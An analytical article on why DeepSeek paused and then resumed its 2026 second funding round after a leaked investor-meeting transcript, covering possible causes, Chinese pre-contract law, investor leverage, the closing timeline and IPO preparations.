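The timing is the best evidence for a connection, apart from what Bloomberg's sources said. The transcript was circulating by the evening of 22 July, and by late on 25 July DeepSeek had told investors they would not be signing. They had expected to sign within days, so DeepSeek seems to have changed its plans at short notice. The transcript was the most conspicuous thing to happen to the company that week.

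"In part" fits two explanations. DeepSeek might have signed on schedule if the transcript had never appeared, with its other worries only making a pause easier to accept. Or it might already have wanted to wait for some other reason, and Liang's annoyance settled the matter, in which case it would probably have paused even without the transcript. Fan and Li's reporting doesn't show which explanation is right.

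Some Chinese coverage dropped the qualifier. At five past midnight on 26 July, less than an hour after PANews's summary appeared, the financial portal 中财网 called Liang's displeasure the "main reason" (*DeepSeek二轮融资突然暂停 5000亿估值计划生变*, 2026). Other outlets kept it, including the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, which wrote "partly due to" in *DeepSeek resumes second funding round at pre money valuation of 500b yuan*. All of them were repeating earlier reports, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond Bloomberg's.

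The main evidence against the causal claim is a denial by a DeepSeek insider. 한 probably reported the same denial from South Korea, but that report left unclear what the insider was denying. The Chinese report, 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026), is clearer. It describes a market rumour that the leak had affected the round, that Liang had decided to suspend it and ordered a review of how DeepSeek discloses information, and that the listing preparations might also stop. The insider called this "not credible" and said that most outside news about the company was false or guesswork.

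The insider was therefore talking about the pause and its cause, so the denial does not count against the transcript's authenticity. The denial was at least partly wrong, because investors later confirmed to Caijing that the round had stopped, but the insider may have been right about the rest. The rumour closely matches 中财网's other article of 26 July, including that article's unsourced parts. But an employee would have had an obvious motive to play the story down. The denial is a reason to be a little less confident in the causal claim, but not to drop it.

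### Why the coverage in May did not stop the first round

Liang's private statements to investors had reached the press before. On 22 May, two days after the online meeting, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek's management had told prospective investors it would put research ahead of short-term commercialisation. In at least one meeting, Liang had also promised to keep releasing open-source models and pursuing AGI. Other sites repeated the story the same day, including the technology blog Creative Collaboration in *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* (2026). Twelve days later, Bloomberg Law reported that investors had begun signing term sheets, and the round closed in mid-June.

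More details came out in June, this time definitely from the four-hour meeting. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that Liang had required investors to promise not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start competing companies. This confidential term of the deal was public by 20 June, but DeepSeek still opened the second round less than a month later, while more quotations from Liang were circulating, as Elsewhere noted.

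Press reports of Liang's private remarks were therefore not enough to stop a round. If frustration caused the pause in July, the publicity must have been worse than before, or the round easier to stop.

The 42-page transcript was much more complete than the May coverage, which summarized Liang's promises in a sentence or two that DeepSeek could have written for a press release. In July, readers could see everything Liang had said at the meeting, including his answers to questions, plus any errors the transcription software had introduced. This gave a founder who dislikes publicity more to object to than a short summary about open source did.

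The transcript was also more sensitive than the May report, which contained nothing about Nvidia deliveries, Huawei's allocation of chips or "noncompliant" chips. Momentum Works, which had no obligation to protect DeepSeek, described parts of the transcript as more sensitive and published only selected questions and answers.

Far more people saw the transcript than the May story, which circulated mainly as business news. The transcript spread widely on Chinese social media while many users were already watching for DeepSeek's next model, as 快科技 noted.

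By July, DeepSeek was also preparing for a stock market listing, which Fortune said could come in the second quarter of 2027. A company about to list has to be careful with statements about its revenue and suppliers, because investors and regulators can later compare them with its prospectus. Its lawyers would generally not want forecasts like Liang's, about revenue from business customers, to appear online. No report connects the listing with the pause, though, and investors were already asking Liang about public shareholders in May.

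DeepSeek's finances had also changed between May and July. In May it had not yet received any outside money, and stopping the fundraising would have put its plans for chips and staff at risk. By July it had more cash than it could quickly spend. Liang might have been just as annoyed in May but held back because DeepSeek needed the money.

All of these things changed between the two rounds, so comparing the rounds cannot show which change mattered. The June coverage of the same meeting did not stop DeepSeek from opening a new round, which is some evidence that the problem was the full text or how widely it spread, rather than that somebody at the meeting had talked.

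### What Liang may have wanted from a pause

Liang could have been frustrated and still signed the agreements, so frustration alone does not explain the pause. He may have stopped because he was angry with the investors, wanted to prevent more leaks, or wanted to wait until people were talking about something else. Each motive would make a different kind of restart likely.

Liang's frustration does not seem to have been aimed at investors as a group. If it had been, he would likely have raised the price, shrunk the round, or excluded people who had been at the May meeting, and he did none of these visibly. The restarted round had about the same size and price as before. The negotiating list still included first-round investors, and by October Tencent and CATL were backing the deal. Fan and Li's sources also tied his frustration to the online reports and did not mention anger at investors.

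Liang could still have been angry with one investor, perhaps among the institutions that had heard nothing about a restart by 5 August. But DeepSeek had far more willing investors than it needed, so it had no reason to call all of them back. Testing this would require a list of who attended the meeting and who later received an allocation, and no such list is public.

If Liang paused the round to prevent further leaks, DeepSeek would be expected to restart it with stricter confidentiality rules and tell fewer people. The restart partly fits this, because it was quiet and DeepSeek did not inform some interested institutions. But nobody has reported new confidentiality agreements or a search for the leaker, and the only account of a review is the unsourced one that the insider denied. By 5 August, Caijing also had the round's size, price and planned signing date. Since the recording was already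 out, DeepSeek could at most use the pause to warn investors that they might lose the deal if they talked.

If Liang wanted attention to fade, DeepSeek would probably have kept the pause short, left the terms unchanged and resumed quietly once there was other news. The restart fits this explanation best. People involved in the deal told 邹 that both DeepSeek and the investors in the talks wanted little publicity for the restarted round. DeepSeek had also released a new model on 31 July, which gave the public something else to discuss. If this was the plan, it went badly at first, because Bloomberg's report of the pause brought the transcript to readers around the world who had never heard of it.

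A short pause followed by a quiet return on the same terms is weaker evidence for Liang's frustration as the cause than it looks, because it would also fit several explanations in which his feelings hardly matter.

### Other possible causes

Bloomberg's "in part" implies at least one other cause, but no outlet has named one from its own sources. The possible causes below draw on facts from published reports, but their connection to the pause is conjecture.

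**Bargaining over price or size** explains the pause poorly. The price hardly changed across the pause, and when the round restarted, the target was still the 50 billion yuan that Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) had reported in The Information. The round eventually reached about 100 billion yuan, so DeepSeek must have raised the target later.

High-Flyer had large losses in July, and the worst of the products it displays fell 22.15%. Two products at Jiuzhang, another fund company, in which Liang directly owns 85%, lost about 21% each. 虎嗅网 reported these figures alongside the news of the restart but did not claim that the losses caused the pause.

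The losses should have made Liang want outside money sooner, since his other businesses might have been less able to support DeepSeek. They could explain a delay only if he had planned to invest in the second round himself, as he did in the first, and suddenly had less cash. Nobody has reported such a plan. Other large Chinese quantitative funds also lost heavily that month, so the losses do not suggest a crisis particular to Liang. Many of them would also have fallen on High-Flyer's clients. Liang had also made about 724 million yuan on paper by 5 August, his share of the profit on stock his funds bought in the listing of Changxin, a memory-chip maker.

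**Legal or political caution** about the chip remarks is more plausible. In an investment agreement, the company usually promises that it has complied with the law. With a remark about "noncompliant" chips circulating online, DeepSeek's lawyers might have wanted to check what the company could safely promise, and investors' lawyers might have asked about the remark. This would explain why DeepSeek stopped the signing in particular. Two weeks would be enough for such a check, though probably not for a government investigation.

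Hsiao's headline placed the pause "amid market and geopolitical scrutiny", but the article's opening mentions only online discussion of the transcript. Coverage by Yicai, which is state-owned, is weak evidence against pressure from Beijing. Yicai reported the remarks openly on 23 July, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, and Fan and Li noted that Chinese media including Yicai had covered the reliance on Nvidia and the gap with the United States. A state-owned outlet would have been unlikely to do this if the authorities had already put the subject off limits, but they could have objected later or complained to DeepSeek without restricting the press.

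Caution would not necessarily compete with frustration. Liang may have been frustrated precisely because the publicity had created legal work just before a signing.

**The late release of V4**, DeepSeek's current family of models, is the most serious alternative explanation for the pause. The company released previews of the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April and was due to release the finished versions in mid-July, but it missed that date. In late July an investor close to DeepSeek told Caijing that the company was under considerable pressure in training its new model. The finished V4-Flash went into public testing on 31 July, but the finished V4-Pro was still not out on 5 August.

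A new model can change what investors will pay. According to 邹, Moonshot, a rival Chinese company, struggled in June to interest investors in its funding round, and some people with allocations spent days trying to pass them on. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to worldwide attention, allocations became scarce and some sellers of existing shares raised their prices. The timing was awkward for DeepSeek, which was about to sign while its own model was late and Kimi K3 was in the news.

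The restart also fits this explanation. V4-Flash had the preview's architecture and size, but additional post-training made it much better at carrying out tasks as an agent. It scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, one point behind the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It cost $0.28 per million output tokens (small pieces of text), compared with $4.29 for GLM-5.2. It quickly became the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. When the round resumed within days, Bloomberg described DeepSeek as "riding high", according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Funding Round to Raise $8 Billion*.

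But V4 was already late when investors were expecting to sign, so the delay alone had not changed DeepSeek's plans. DeepSeek also restarted fundraising without V4-Pro, and it did not ask for a higher share price after V4-Flash's success. It might have feared having to accept a lower price, but that would be strange for a company with at least 50 billion yuan of unmet demand.

The dates fit a combination of the publicity and V4's delay better than the delay alone. DeepSeek may have been willing to sign while its model was late, but once the transcript spread, preferred to wait until it had something new to show. The publicity and Liang's reaction to it would then explain when the round stopped, and V4-Flash would help explain why it resumed so soon.

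## What investors could do while the round was on hold

Investors who heard in late July that DeepSeek would not be signing could wait, ask for news or put their money elsewhere. They had no realistic way to make DeepSeek sign, because Chinese law gives investors little protection before a contract exists and DeepSeek had more offers than it needed.

### Who was waiting

The first-round shareholders on Zou's negotiating list were the safest. They had paid for their existing stakes, but nobody has reported that they had committed anything to the second round. According to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which retells an article in The Information, they also received privileged financial information and preferential rights to take part in later rounds.

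A right of this kind usually lets a shareholder buy enough new shares to keep its percentage of the company. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for about 2.85% of DeepSeek, based on the valuation implied by Korrun's filing. If DeepSeek sold 50 billion yuan of new shares at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan and Tencent bought none, Tencent's stake would fall to about 2.59%. Tencent would have to invest about 1.4 billion yuan to stay at 2.85%. But it could use the right only if DeepSeek held a round, and the right would not normally oblige DeepSeek to hold one or to sign by a certain day.

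These shareholders were also partly protected against a higher price. If DeepSeek had raised the price after the pause, they would have paid more for new shares, but their existing shares would have been worth more too.

Institutions on the waiting list owned no DeepSeek shares that would gain value and offset a higher price for new ones. They had made no binding commitment to DeepSeek, though they had probably paid lawyers and may have kept cash ready. They risked losing their place in the round, and they knew less about DeepSeek's finances than the existing shareholders they were competing with.

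Investors who took part through funds were the most exposed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Financing Story*, found roughly 100 institutions and individuals behind the ten institutions on the first round's investor list. Insurers supplied much of IDG Capital's 3 billion yuan, and companies connected with the bottled-water brand Nongfu Spring also contributed. Monolith's backers included state investors from Zhejiang and Shanghai and the distiller Yanghe.

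Investors who go through a fund sign with its manager, as Korrun did with Monolith, so they may have to pay the fund before DeepSeek owes it anything. If a manager had raised money for the second round on similar terms, its investors would have been committed in late July while DeepSeek could still withdraw. Their cash could have sat idle, and they would probably have borne the fund's costs if the deal had collapsed. The reports on the pause do not name any fund in this position.

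### Chinese law before a contract is signed

DeepSeek is in Hangzhou and took only yuan in its first round, so Chinese law would almost certainly apply to its negotiations. Under Article 490 of China's Civil Code, a written contract normally comes into existence when both sides have signed or stamped it. It can also come into existence earlier if one side has performed its main obligation and the other has accepted, for example if an investor had paid and DeepSeek had kept the money. Nobody has reported such a payment. The investors in Fan and Li's account therefore could not demand shares.

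Article 500 deals with misconduct during negotiations. A party has to compensate the other side for losses it causes in any of these ways:

- negotiating in bad faith under the pretence of wanting a contract
- deliberately hiding important facts about the contract, or giving false information
- otherwise violating the principle of good faith.

Suppose the bakery's owners never meant to sell shares, and kept an investor talking for a month only to stop her from buying the bakery across the street. She could claim compensation under Article 500. She probably has no claim if the owners do want her money but tell her on Wednesday that they won't be ready to sign on Friday.

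DeepSeek's notice looks much more like the Wednesday call. The company told investors about the delay before the expected signing and later resumed and completed the round, so it is hard to argue that the negotiations were a sham. An investor might have had a better case if DeepSeek had encouraged them to keep spending money on the deal after it had decided to stop, but there is no evidence that it did.

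DeepSeek gave the notice verbally, which makes little legal difference because Article 500 does not require a party to postpone talks in writing. But without a written record, an investor would have trouble proving a claim that DeepSeek had promised a signing date over the phone, and DeepSeek would have trouble proving whom it had warned.

The institutions that had not heard about the restart by 5 August had a somewhat stronger complaint. They could argue that DeepSeek had let them believe the whole round was on hold while it negotiated with others, and any that had turned down another investment because of that belief could claim a loss. But DeepSeek did not owe every interested institution a place in the round, and Caijing made the restart public that same day. An institution would also have to show that DeepSeek's silence was a breach of good faith, when the company may just not have contacted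 it yet.

Even a successful claim would probably not bring in much. Compensation for failed negotiations usually covers wasted costs, such as lawyers' fees, but not the profit an investor hoped to make. Few institutions would sue to recover a few weeks of legal fees from a company whose shares they still wanted to buy.

A term sheet might have helped, depending on its wording. Article 495 makes an agreement to sign a contract within a certain period binding in its own right, so a party that then refuses to sign can be liable. Under a 2023 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court, a letter of intent that only expresses interest in a deal does not count as such an agreement. An investor would have needed a document in which DeepSeek promised to sign by a deadline, and a short pause would have broken that promise only if it ran past the deadline.

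### Whether DeepSeek could pursue the leaker

Article 501 prohibits negotiating parties from disclosing or improperly using trade secrets and other confidential information they learn in the talks, even if no contract follows. A party that does so must compensate the other for any resulting loss.

If an investor at the 20 May meeting leaked the recording, DeepSeek would have a good argument that the leak broke Article 501. The host had asked for confidentiality, and DeepSeek's chip supply and Huawei's allocation are things a company would expect investors to keep private. Liang's thoughts about restraint are less obviously confidential.

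DeepSeek would still have to identify the leaker. Liu reports that each institution had two places at the meeting and that DeepSeek had mostly chosen its investors by then. If only the ten institutions on the final list attended, about 20 people were invited, though their colleagues could also have listened in. Someone who only passed on the file and had never negotiated with DeepSeek would probably fall outside Article 501, though other laws on trade secrets might apply.

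Proving a loss would be even harder. DeepSeek itself chose to pause the round, which restarted at about the same price. The company's relations with Huawei or with officials might have suffered, but a court would struggle to put a figure on that.

Many institutions on the July waiting list probably did not attend the May meeting, because DeepSeek had already settled on most of its first-round investors. They may have been waiting because of a leak they had nothing to do with. Article 501 would not have helped them against the leaker, because the confidential information belonged to DeepSeek.

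DeepSeek could punish a leaker more easily by refusing to sell them more shares. A first-round shareholder's preferential right to join later rounds might prevent this, unless that right depended on keeping the company's secrets.

Nobody has reported a legal claim by an investor over the pause, or by DeepSeek over the leak. Chinese investment contracts often send disputes to private arbitration, so a claim could exist without the public knowing. But investors had little to gain from a claim, and one by DeepSeek would have drawn more attention to the leaked transcript.

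### Why a threat to leave would have been weak

Investors' main source of bargaining power, the ability to take their money elsewhere, gave them little leverage over DeepSeek. The first round had attracted more than 100 billion yuan of interest, of which DeepSeek took about half, and Zou reported that the investors left out kept competing for allocations when the second round opened.

The shortage of shares for outsiders may have been worse than those figures indicate, because they supplied only about 31 billion yuan of the money DeepSeek took. If the whole 100 billion of interest came from outsiders, DeepSeek turned away about 70 billion of it.

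Expressions of interest can overstate demand, because investors can make them without committing money, and those who expect a company to cut their allocation often ask for more than they want. The 100 billion figure is also one person's estimate. The eventual size of the second round, close to 100 billion yuan, is better evidence that much of the demand was real.

So much money was waiting to be invested that an investor who withdrew would mainly have made room for another. Something similar seems to have happened in the first round. Liu heard that Monolith's investment grew from 1.5 billion to 3 billion yuan because a change in the national AI fund's allocation had freed up some shares.

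Investors won one concession from DeepSeek in the first round. It initially wanted at least 5 billion yuan from each institution, but very few Chinese venture funds can put even 3 billion into a single deal. Several repeatedly asked to split their investment between funds, and DeepSeek lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion and became more flexible about how they invested. DeepSeek was willing to bargain when its terms kept out investors it wanted. The pause, by contrast, held up everyone, and investors competing for the same shares had little reason to protest together.

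### The rights first-round investors had accepted

First-round shareholders could not use their existing stakes to pressure Liang either. Most public information about their rights comes from a 15 June article by Yang and colleagues in The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal.

According to that article, as summarized by Reuters in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, investors had to invest through a limited partnership managed by Liang rather than directly in DeepSeek. They received no voting rights and accepted a five-year lock-up. Only the national AI fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and was free to sell. Reuters could not immediately verify any of this.

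Other outlets' reports are not all independent support. Gordon's *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (2026) credits The Information for the terms. Chowdhry's *DeepSeek Reportedly Raises $7.4 Billion At More Than $50 Billion Valuation* cites the Wall Street Journal for the partnership and the five-year holding period, but it's unclear whether the Journal had its own sources.

The company register independently lists the private investors' partnership separately from the national AI fund, as Yang and colleagues' sources had described. This makes their account of the votes and the lock-up more believable, though the shareholdings do not confirm either.

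In a limited partnership, the manager makes the decisions and the other partners mainly supply money. Liang would therefore control the partnership's votes in DeepSeek as well as his own. The Information called this "absolute control".

The investors lost little power by giving up their votes, because the partnership's 8.52% stake in DeepSeek was too small to outvote Liang. Small shareholders in private companies usually rely on other protections, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, but nobody has reported that DeepSeek granted its private investors either. The national AI fund had a vote, but its 0.28% stake was too small to force DeepSeek to resume the round. The fund may have had political influence, but there is no report that it used any during the pause.

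The five-year lock-up also prevented unhappy shareholders from selling. If it runs from the closing in June 2026, it ends in mid-2031. If DeepSeek lists in the second quarter of 2027, private investors might have to hold their shares for about four years after public trading begins.

GMT Eight traced Liang's demand that investors not recruit DeepSeek's employees to a different source, an outlet affiliated with the Chinese business site 36Kr, and noted that nobody had independently verified it. The details match those in Liu's article for Elsewhere, which calls the demand Liang's most important requirement for both companies and venture funds. The Low Down's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round*, a summary of the same article, adds that investors must not let the other AI companies they invest in recruit DeepSeek's staff. That would be a much broader promise, and a fund with a minority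 stake in a rival might be unable to keep it.

None of the July reports said whether the second round would have the same terms as the first. An institution on the waiting list may therefore have been waiting for shares it could not vote or sell for years.

### Moonshot and other places for the money

Moonshot was the most obvious alternative, since it was raising money at the same time and its Kimi K3 model had just been a success. At the end of July it completed a round at a valuation of about $31.5 billion and immediately opened another at $50 billion, according to 邹.

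An investor who gave up on DeepSeek after the call in late July was probably too late for Moonshot's cheaper round. Moonshot's new valuation was 59% higher, while DeepSeek was asking for roughly 40% more than in its first round. In June, before Kimi K3, people were selling existing Moonshot shares at a valuation of $18 billion. Moonshot was still worth less than DeepSeek, but its price had risen much faster.

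Moonshot offered a quicker way to get money back. Gordon reported that the company was preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months. Its existing shares were also trading privately. DeepSeek's lock-up prevented first-round investors from selling their shares, so anyone who wanted DeepSeek shares during the pause could not buy from them.

Moonshot expected to complete its new round in August, so an institution with enough cash to invest in only one of the two companies might have had to commit to Moonshot before knowing whether DeepSeek would sign.

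Larger investors could back both DeepSeek and its rivals. DeepSeek had initially preferred institutions with no stake in another developer of large models, but Liu thought this was probably impossible for a leading fund. Monolith and Loyal Valley Capital had both invested in Moonshot before they joined DeepSeek's first round. One dealmaker told Zou that pricing these companies is essentially like pricing an option, a right that could end up worth a great deal or nothing. An investor who thinks this way has good reason to own shares in several of them, and would not see Moonshot shares as a full replacement for DeepSeek shares.

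Moonshot might have suited foreign-backed funds better, but DeepSeek's insistence on yuan had already kept many of them out, so the pause would not have changed their plans.

Investors could also buy shares in listed Chinese AI companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which had both been trading in Hong Kong since January. In mid-June, Jiang and Chen put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion, well above DeepSeek's, and MiniMax's at $17.7 billion. An institution able to invest in Hong Kong could buy these shares and sell them when DeepSeek asked for money, but the price might have fallen by then.

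### Whether any investor left

No report names an investor who left DeepSeek's second round because of the pause, or who moved money from DeepSeek to Moonshot. The investor who told Yicai about turning down DeepSeek complained about how little the company had disclosed, not about a delay.

Some investors may have left without anyone reporting it. They had no reason to announce withdrawing from a deal they had never publicly joined, and DeepSeek could have given their allocations to others. But Tencent and CATL, the two largest outside investors from the first round, were among the backers in October, so they had not been deterred.

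## How much time the second round lost

DeepSeek resumed the second round within about two weeks but did not complete it until October, nearly three months after investors had expected to sign. The pause probably accounts for at most about a month of that delay, because DeepSeek set a new signing date after the restart and then missed that date too.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Bloomberg reports the pause. Investors had expected to sign within days. |
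| 5 August | Caijing reports that the round has restarted and that DeepSeek plans to sign in late August. |
| 6 August | Bloomberg also reports the restart. |
| 9 September | A Chinese financial site describes the round as nearly over, at 50 billion yuan. |
| 6 October | Bloomberg reports that DeepSeek is close to securing at least 80 billion yuan. |
| 22 October | The Wall Street Journal reports that DeepSeek has completed the round at $15 billion, about 100 billion yuan. |
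| 17 November | The company register records the new shareholder. |

### A restart without an announcement

No report gives the date the round restarted. A private company doesn't have to announce a restart and can phone the investors it wants. DeepSeek and the investors in the talks hoped to keep the restart quiet, but several people involved in the deal talked to 邹, whose article was online by 9:20 a.m. on 5 August.

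Because DeepSeek restarted the talks quietly, the pause ended at different times for different investors. It was over by 5 August for those in the talks. For institutions that had not heard about the restart, it lasted until DeepSeek called or they read the news. If DeepSeek never called some of them, it had in effect rejected them.

### When the round closed

The deal was still unfinished in early October. Reuters' *DeepSeek set to net over $12b in new fundraising, source says* (2026) cites two people who expected DeepSeek to complete it that month. 旧叔 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek 站在了 IPO 门前*, a Huxiu article that draws on Bloomberg's report, that the estimate of nearly 100 billion yuan came from term sheets that investors had signed, so some of them had probably not yet signed the binding agreement on 6 October.

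The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that the round was complete, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). If both reports are right, the round was completed between 6 and 22 October.

DeepSeek's operating company registered a new shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, on 17 November, and National Business Daily reported the change two days later. IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that registered capital rose by 21.1%, from about 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, 21.1% more shares would cost about 105.5 billion. This matches the top of the 100 to 105.5 billion range that a source gave Securities Times for the size of the round, so the November registration seems to cover the whole round and not just a first instalment.

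DeepSeek completed the first round on 16 June, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026), and registered the new capital 28 days later. Counting back 28 days from 17 November gives 20 October, two days before the Wall Street Journal's report. Paperwork doesn't always take the same time, but 20 October is a reasonable estimate of when the second round closed.

An investor may have joined the second round late. DeepSeek registered another change of investors on 24 November, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026), which gives no details of who joined or left. The late investor could be the national AI fund, which had invested directly in the first round and reportedly planned to join the second.

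### Three ways to measure the delay

Bloomberg's report of the pause and Caijing's report of the restart are 11 days apart. The pause itself could have been a little longer or shorter, because DeepSeek may have told investors a day or two before Bloomberg published and may have restarted the talks some days before Caijing found out. If the transcript caused the pause, DeepSeek could not have stopped the round before the evening of 22 July, so the pause lasted two weeks at most.

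The planned signing slipped by three to five weeks, depending on the exact dates used. Investors had expected to sign around the last week of July, but after the restart DeepSeek planned to sign in late August.

If the agreements had been ready in July, DeepSeek could have signed them within days of restarting. A wait of several weeks would probably mean it had something else to do first. DeepSeek may have wanted to change the agreements or bring in more investors, or the documents may have been less ready than the investors believed.

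The second round closed an estimated nine or ten weeks late. Signing was planned for the last week of July, and the round closed about twelve weeks later, on 20 October, but part of that gap would have passed even without a delay. The first round went from term sheets to closing within about two weeks, and at that speed the second would have closed by mid-August.

### How much of the delay came from the pause

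The late-August date is the best guide to how much time the second round lost to the pause. DeepSeek set that date knowing how long the pause had lasted, so the date included whatever time the company thought it needed to recover. The further seven weeks or more between late August and 20 October need another explanation.

No report says whether anybody signed in late August. On 9 September, 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) still repeated the plan, although the date had passed. The same day, Zhitong Finance's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026) described the round as nearly over and put its size at 50 billion yuan. Investors may have agreed to the original 50 billion before DeepSeek decided to take more. But Zhitong Finance gave no source for this description, and it may have been wrong.

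The most obvious reason for the later delay is that the round grew, from 50 billion yuan in the September report to more than 80 billion four weeks later. With more investors, a company has more allocations to settle, more buyers to check and more legal documents to prepare. Hangzhou Chengyan gained 31 partners, according to IT Home, compared with ten institutions on the first round's investor list. The difference in the number of investor groups is smaller, because CATL alone invested through three funds.

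Liang had also started to vet the final investors himself, which could easily slow down a round with this many participants. Some institutions with allocations were bringing in other people's money through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies or partnerships that exist to make a single investment. A Hong Kong family office told the Financial Times that it had recently been offered investments in DeepSeek through eight different channels (黄, 2026, *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*). The vetting might have been one of the unnamed reasons for the pause, but 黄 does not say when it began.

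DeepSeek was also changing the terms. 腾讯科技, the technology news desk of Tencent, which is an investor in DeepSeek, reported in *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) that DeepSeek was using the second round to adapt its shareholding structure and lock-up periods to the rules of the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's technology board. New investors might have to hold their shares for three years instead of five. Lawyers would have had to redraft the agreements, which might also explain why DeepSeek needed three weeks between the restart and the planned signing. However, 腾讯科技 does not connect the changes with any delay.

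The pause also seems a minor factor when the second round is compared with the first. The first round opened in April and closed on 16 June, so it took between seven and eleven weeks. The second took 100 days from the first news on 14 July to the Wall Street Journal's report. Without the 11-day pause, it would still have taken almost 13 weeks, longer than the first.

The pause may have caused all nine or ten weeks of the delay by keeping the round open long enough to grow. If DeepSeek had signed with its investors in July, it could have closed the round at 50 billion yuan in August, and the investors who joined later would have had to wait for another round.

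A larger round was possible before the pause, because the 10 billion yuan in Bloomberg's July report was a minimum. DeepSeek had a second chance to close at 50 billion yuan in late August. If it kept the round open then to raise more, the pause did not force that decision.

### Whether the stock market listing slipped

DeepSeek began preparing for a listing before the pause. On 17 June, the day after the first round closed, the Shanghai exchange published guidance on how developers of large AI models could list under the STAR Market's fifth standard, which does not require a company to be profitable. According to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), an applicant must have at least one large model in wide use and disclose figures such as its number of users. The lack of a profit requirement helps DeepSeek, which lost about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

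Bloomberg reported the original IPO timetable on 14 July. DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial reports by the end of December and planned to apply to list at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*. The shares would start trading in 2027. 金融界's *DeepSeek被曝最快年底递交A股上市申请，IPO前还要再融100亿* (2026) adds that the application date depended on when the accounts were ready and that the plan could change with market conditions and DeepSeek's results.

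By September, there was no sign that the pause had disrupted this plan. DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a large Chinese investment bank, to prepare the listing. Reuters' sources said the company wanted to begin the listing process in 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). DeepSeek also appointed a finance chief, Yan Wentao, a natural step for a company preparing its accounts for a listing. So if the preparations did stop in July, as 中财网 reported without giving a source, they had resumed by September.

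"Begin the process" is a weaker goal than applying. Before a company can apply to list in mainland China, a securities firm must tutor its managers and main shareholders in the duties of a listed company. 腾讯科技 reported the goal as a likely application before the end of the year. But the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, which 金融界 cited on 9 September, had heard that CITIC was still examining DeepSeek's business and that the two had not signed a formal tutoring agreement.

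Tutoring normally lasts at least three months, so even if DeepSeek had signed the agreement the next day, it could hardly have applied before mid-December. The earliest date in the July plan was becoming hard to meet, though early 2027 remained realistic. The 11-day pause in the share sale is unlikely to be the reason, since the accountants and CITIC could continue most of their work while investors waited.

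The round's late closing could have mattered more because, according to 旧叔, DeepSeek planned to reorganise the company after the money arrived, in preparation for a listing in early 2027. Closing in October instead of August left less time for that. But the accounts were not due until the end of December, so DeepSeek could lose some weeks on the round without postponing its listing application.

The October reports suggest that DeepSeek's timetable had, if anything, sped up. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the company was accelerating its preparations for a possible Shanghai listing early in 2027, whereas Fortune had written in July that the listing could come in the second quarter. The two may not mean the same thing by "listing", because some reports use it for a company's application and others for the first day of trading. If the Journal meant trading, DeepSeek was planning to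 list sooner than it had been in July.

DeepSeek still had formal steps to complete before it could list in Shanghai. Only a joint-stock company can list there, and IT Home's report of 26 November still used a limited liability company's name for DeepSeek's operating company, so it had apparently not converted. By early December nobody had reported a listing application, but under the July plan DeepSeek did not need to have applied yet.

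## What the delay cost or gained investors

Because of the delay, investors lost at most about 4% of the shares they could otherwise have bought, and probably none. After restarting the round in August, DeepSeek kept the restart price and sold roughly twice as many shares as planned. Institutions that would have been shut out of a 50 billion yuan round benefited most.

### What 1 billion yuan would have bought

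Before the pause, Bloomberg reported a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan. At the restart, DeepSeek was asking for around 500 billion, according to Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. If the valuation rose from 480 billion to 500 billion yuan, each share cost 4.2% more. The stake that 1 billion yuan buys also depends on how much other investors put in.

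| Pre-money valuation (billion yuan) | New money (billion yuan) | Stake for 1 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 10 | 0.204% |
| 500 | 50 | 0.182% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.167% |

The last stake is almost a fifth smaller than the first, but only the part of that drop due to the price rise is a real cost. The bakery's investor put in 20 million yuan and got 20% of a business worth 100 million. If a second investor puts in another 20 million at the same 10 yuan a share, the first investor's stake falls to 16.7%. But the bakery then has 20 million more in the bank and is worth 120 million, so the first investor's stake is still worth 20 million.

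The same goes for DeepSeek. A 0.182% stake in a company worth 550 billion yuan and a 0.167% stake in one worth 600 billion yuan are both worth 1 billion yuan. But the price rise leaves the investor with 4% fewer shares for the same money. On an investment of 1 billion yuan, the missing shares would be worth about 42 million yuan.

A larger round can still leave investors worse off if the company wastes the extra cash, or if the shares were a bargain that more buyers now share. Suppose DeepSeek's business was really worth 700 billion yuan before the new money. An investor's 1 billion yuan would then have bought shares worth 1.36 billion in a 50 billion round and 1.33 billion in a 100 billion round, a slightly smaller profit.

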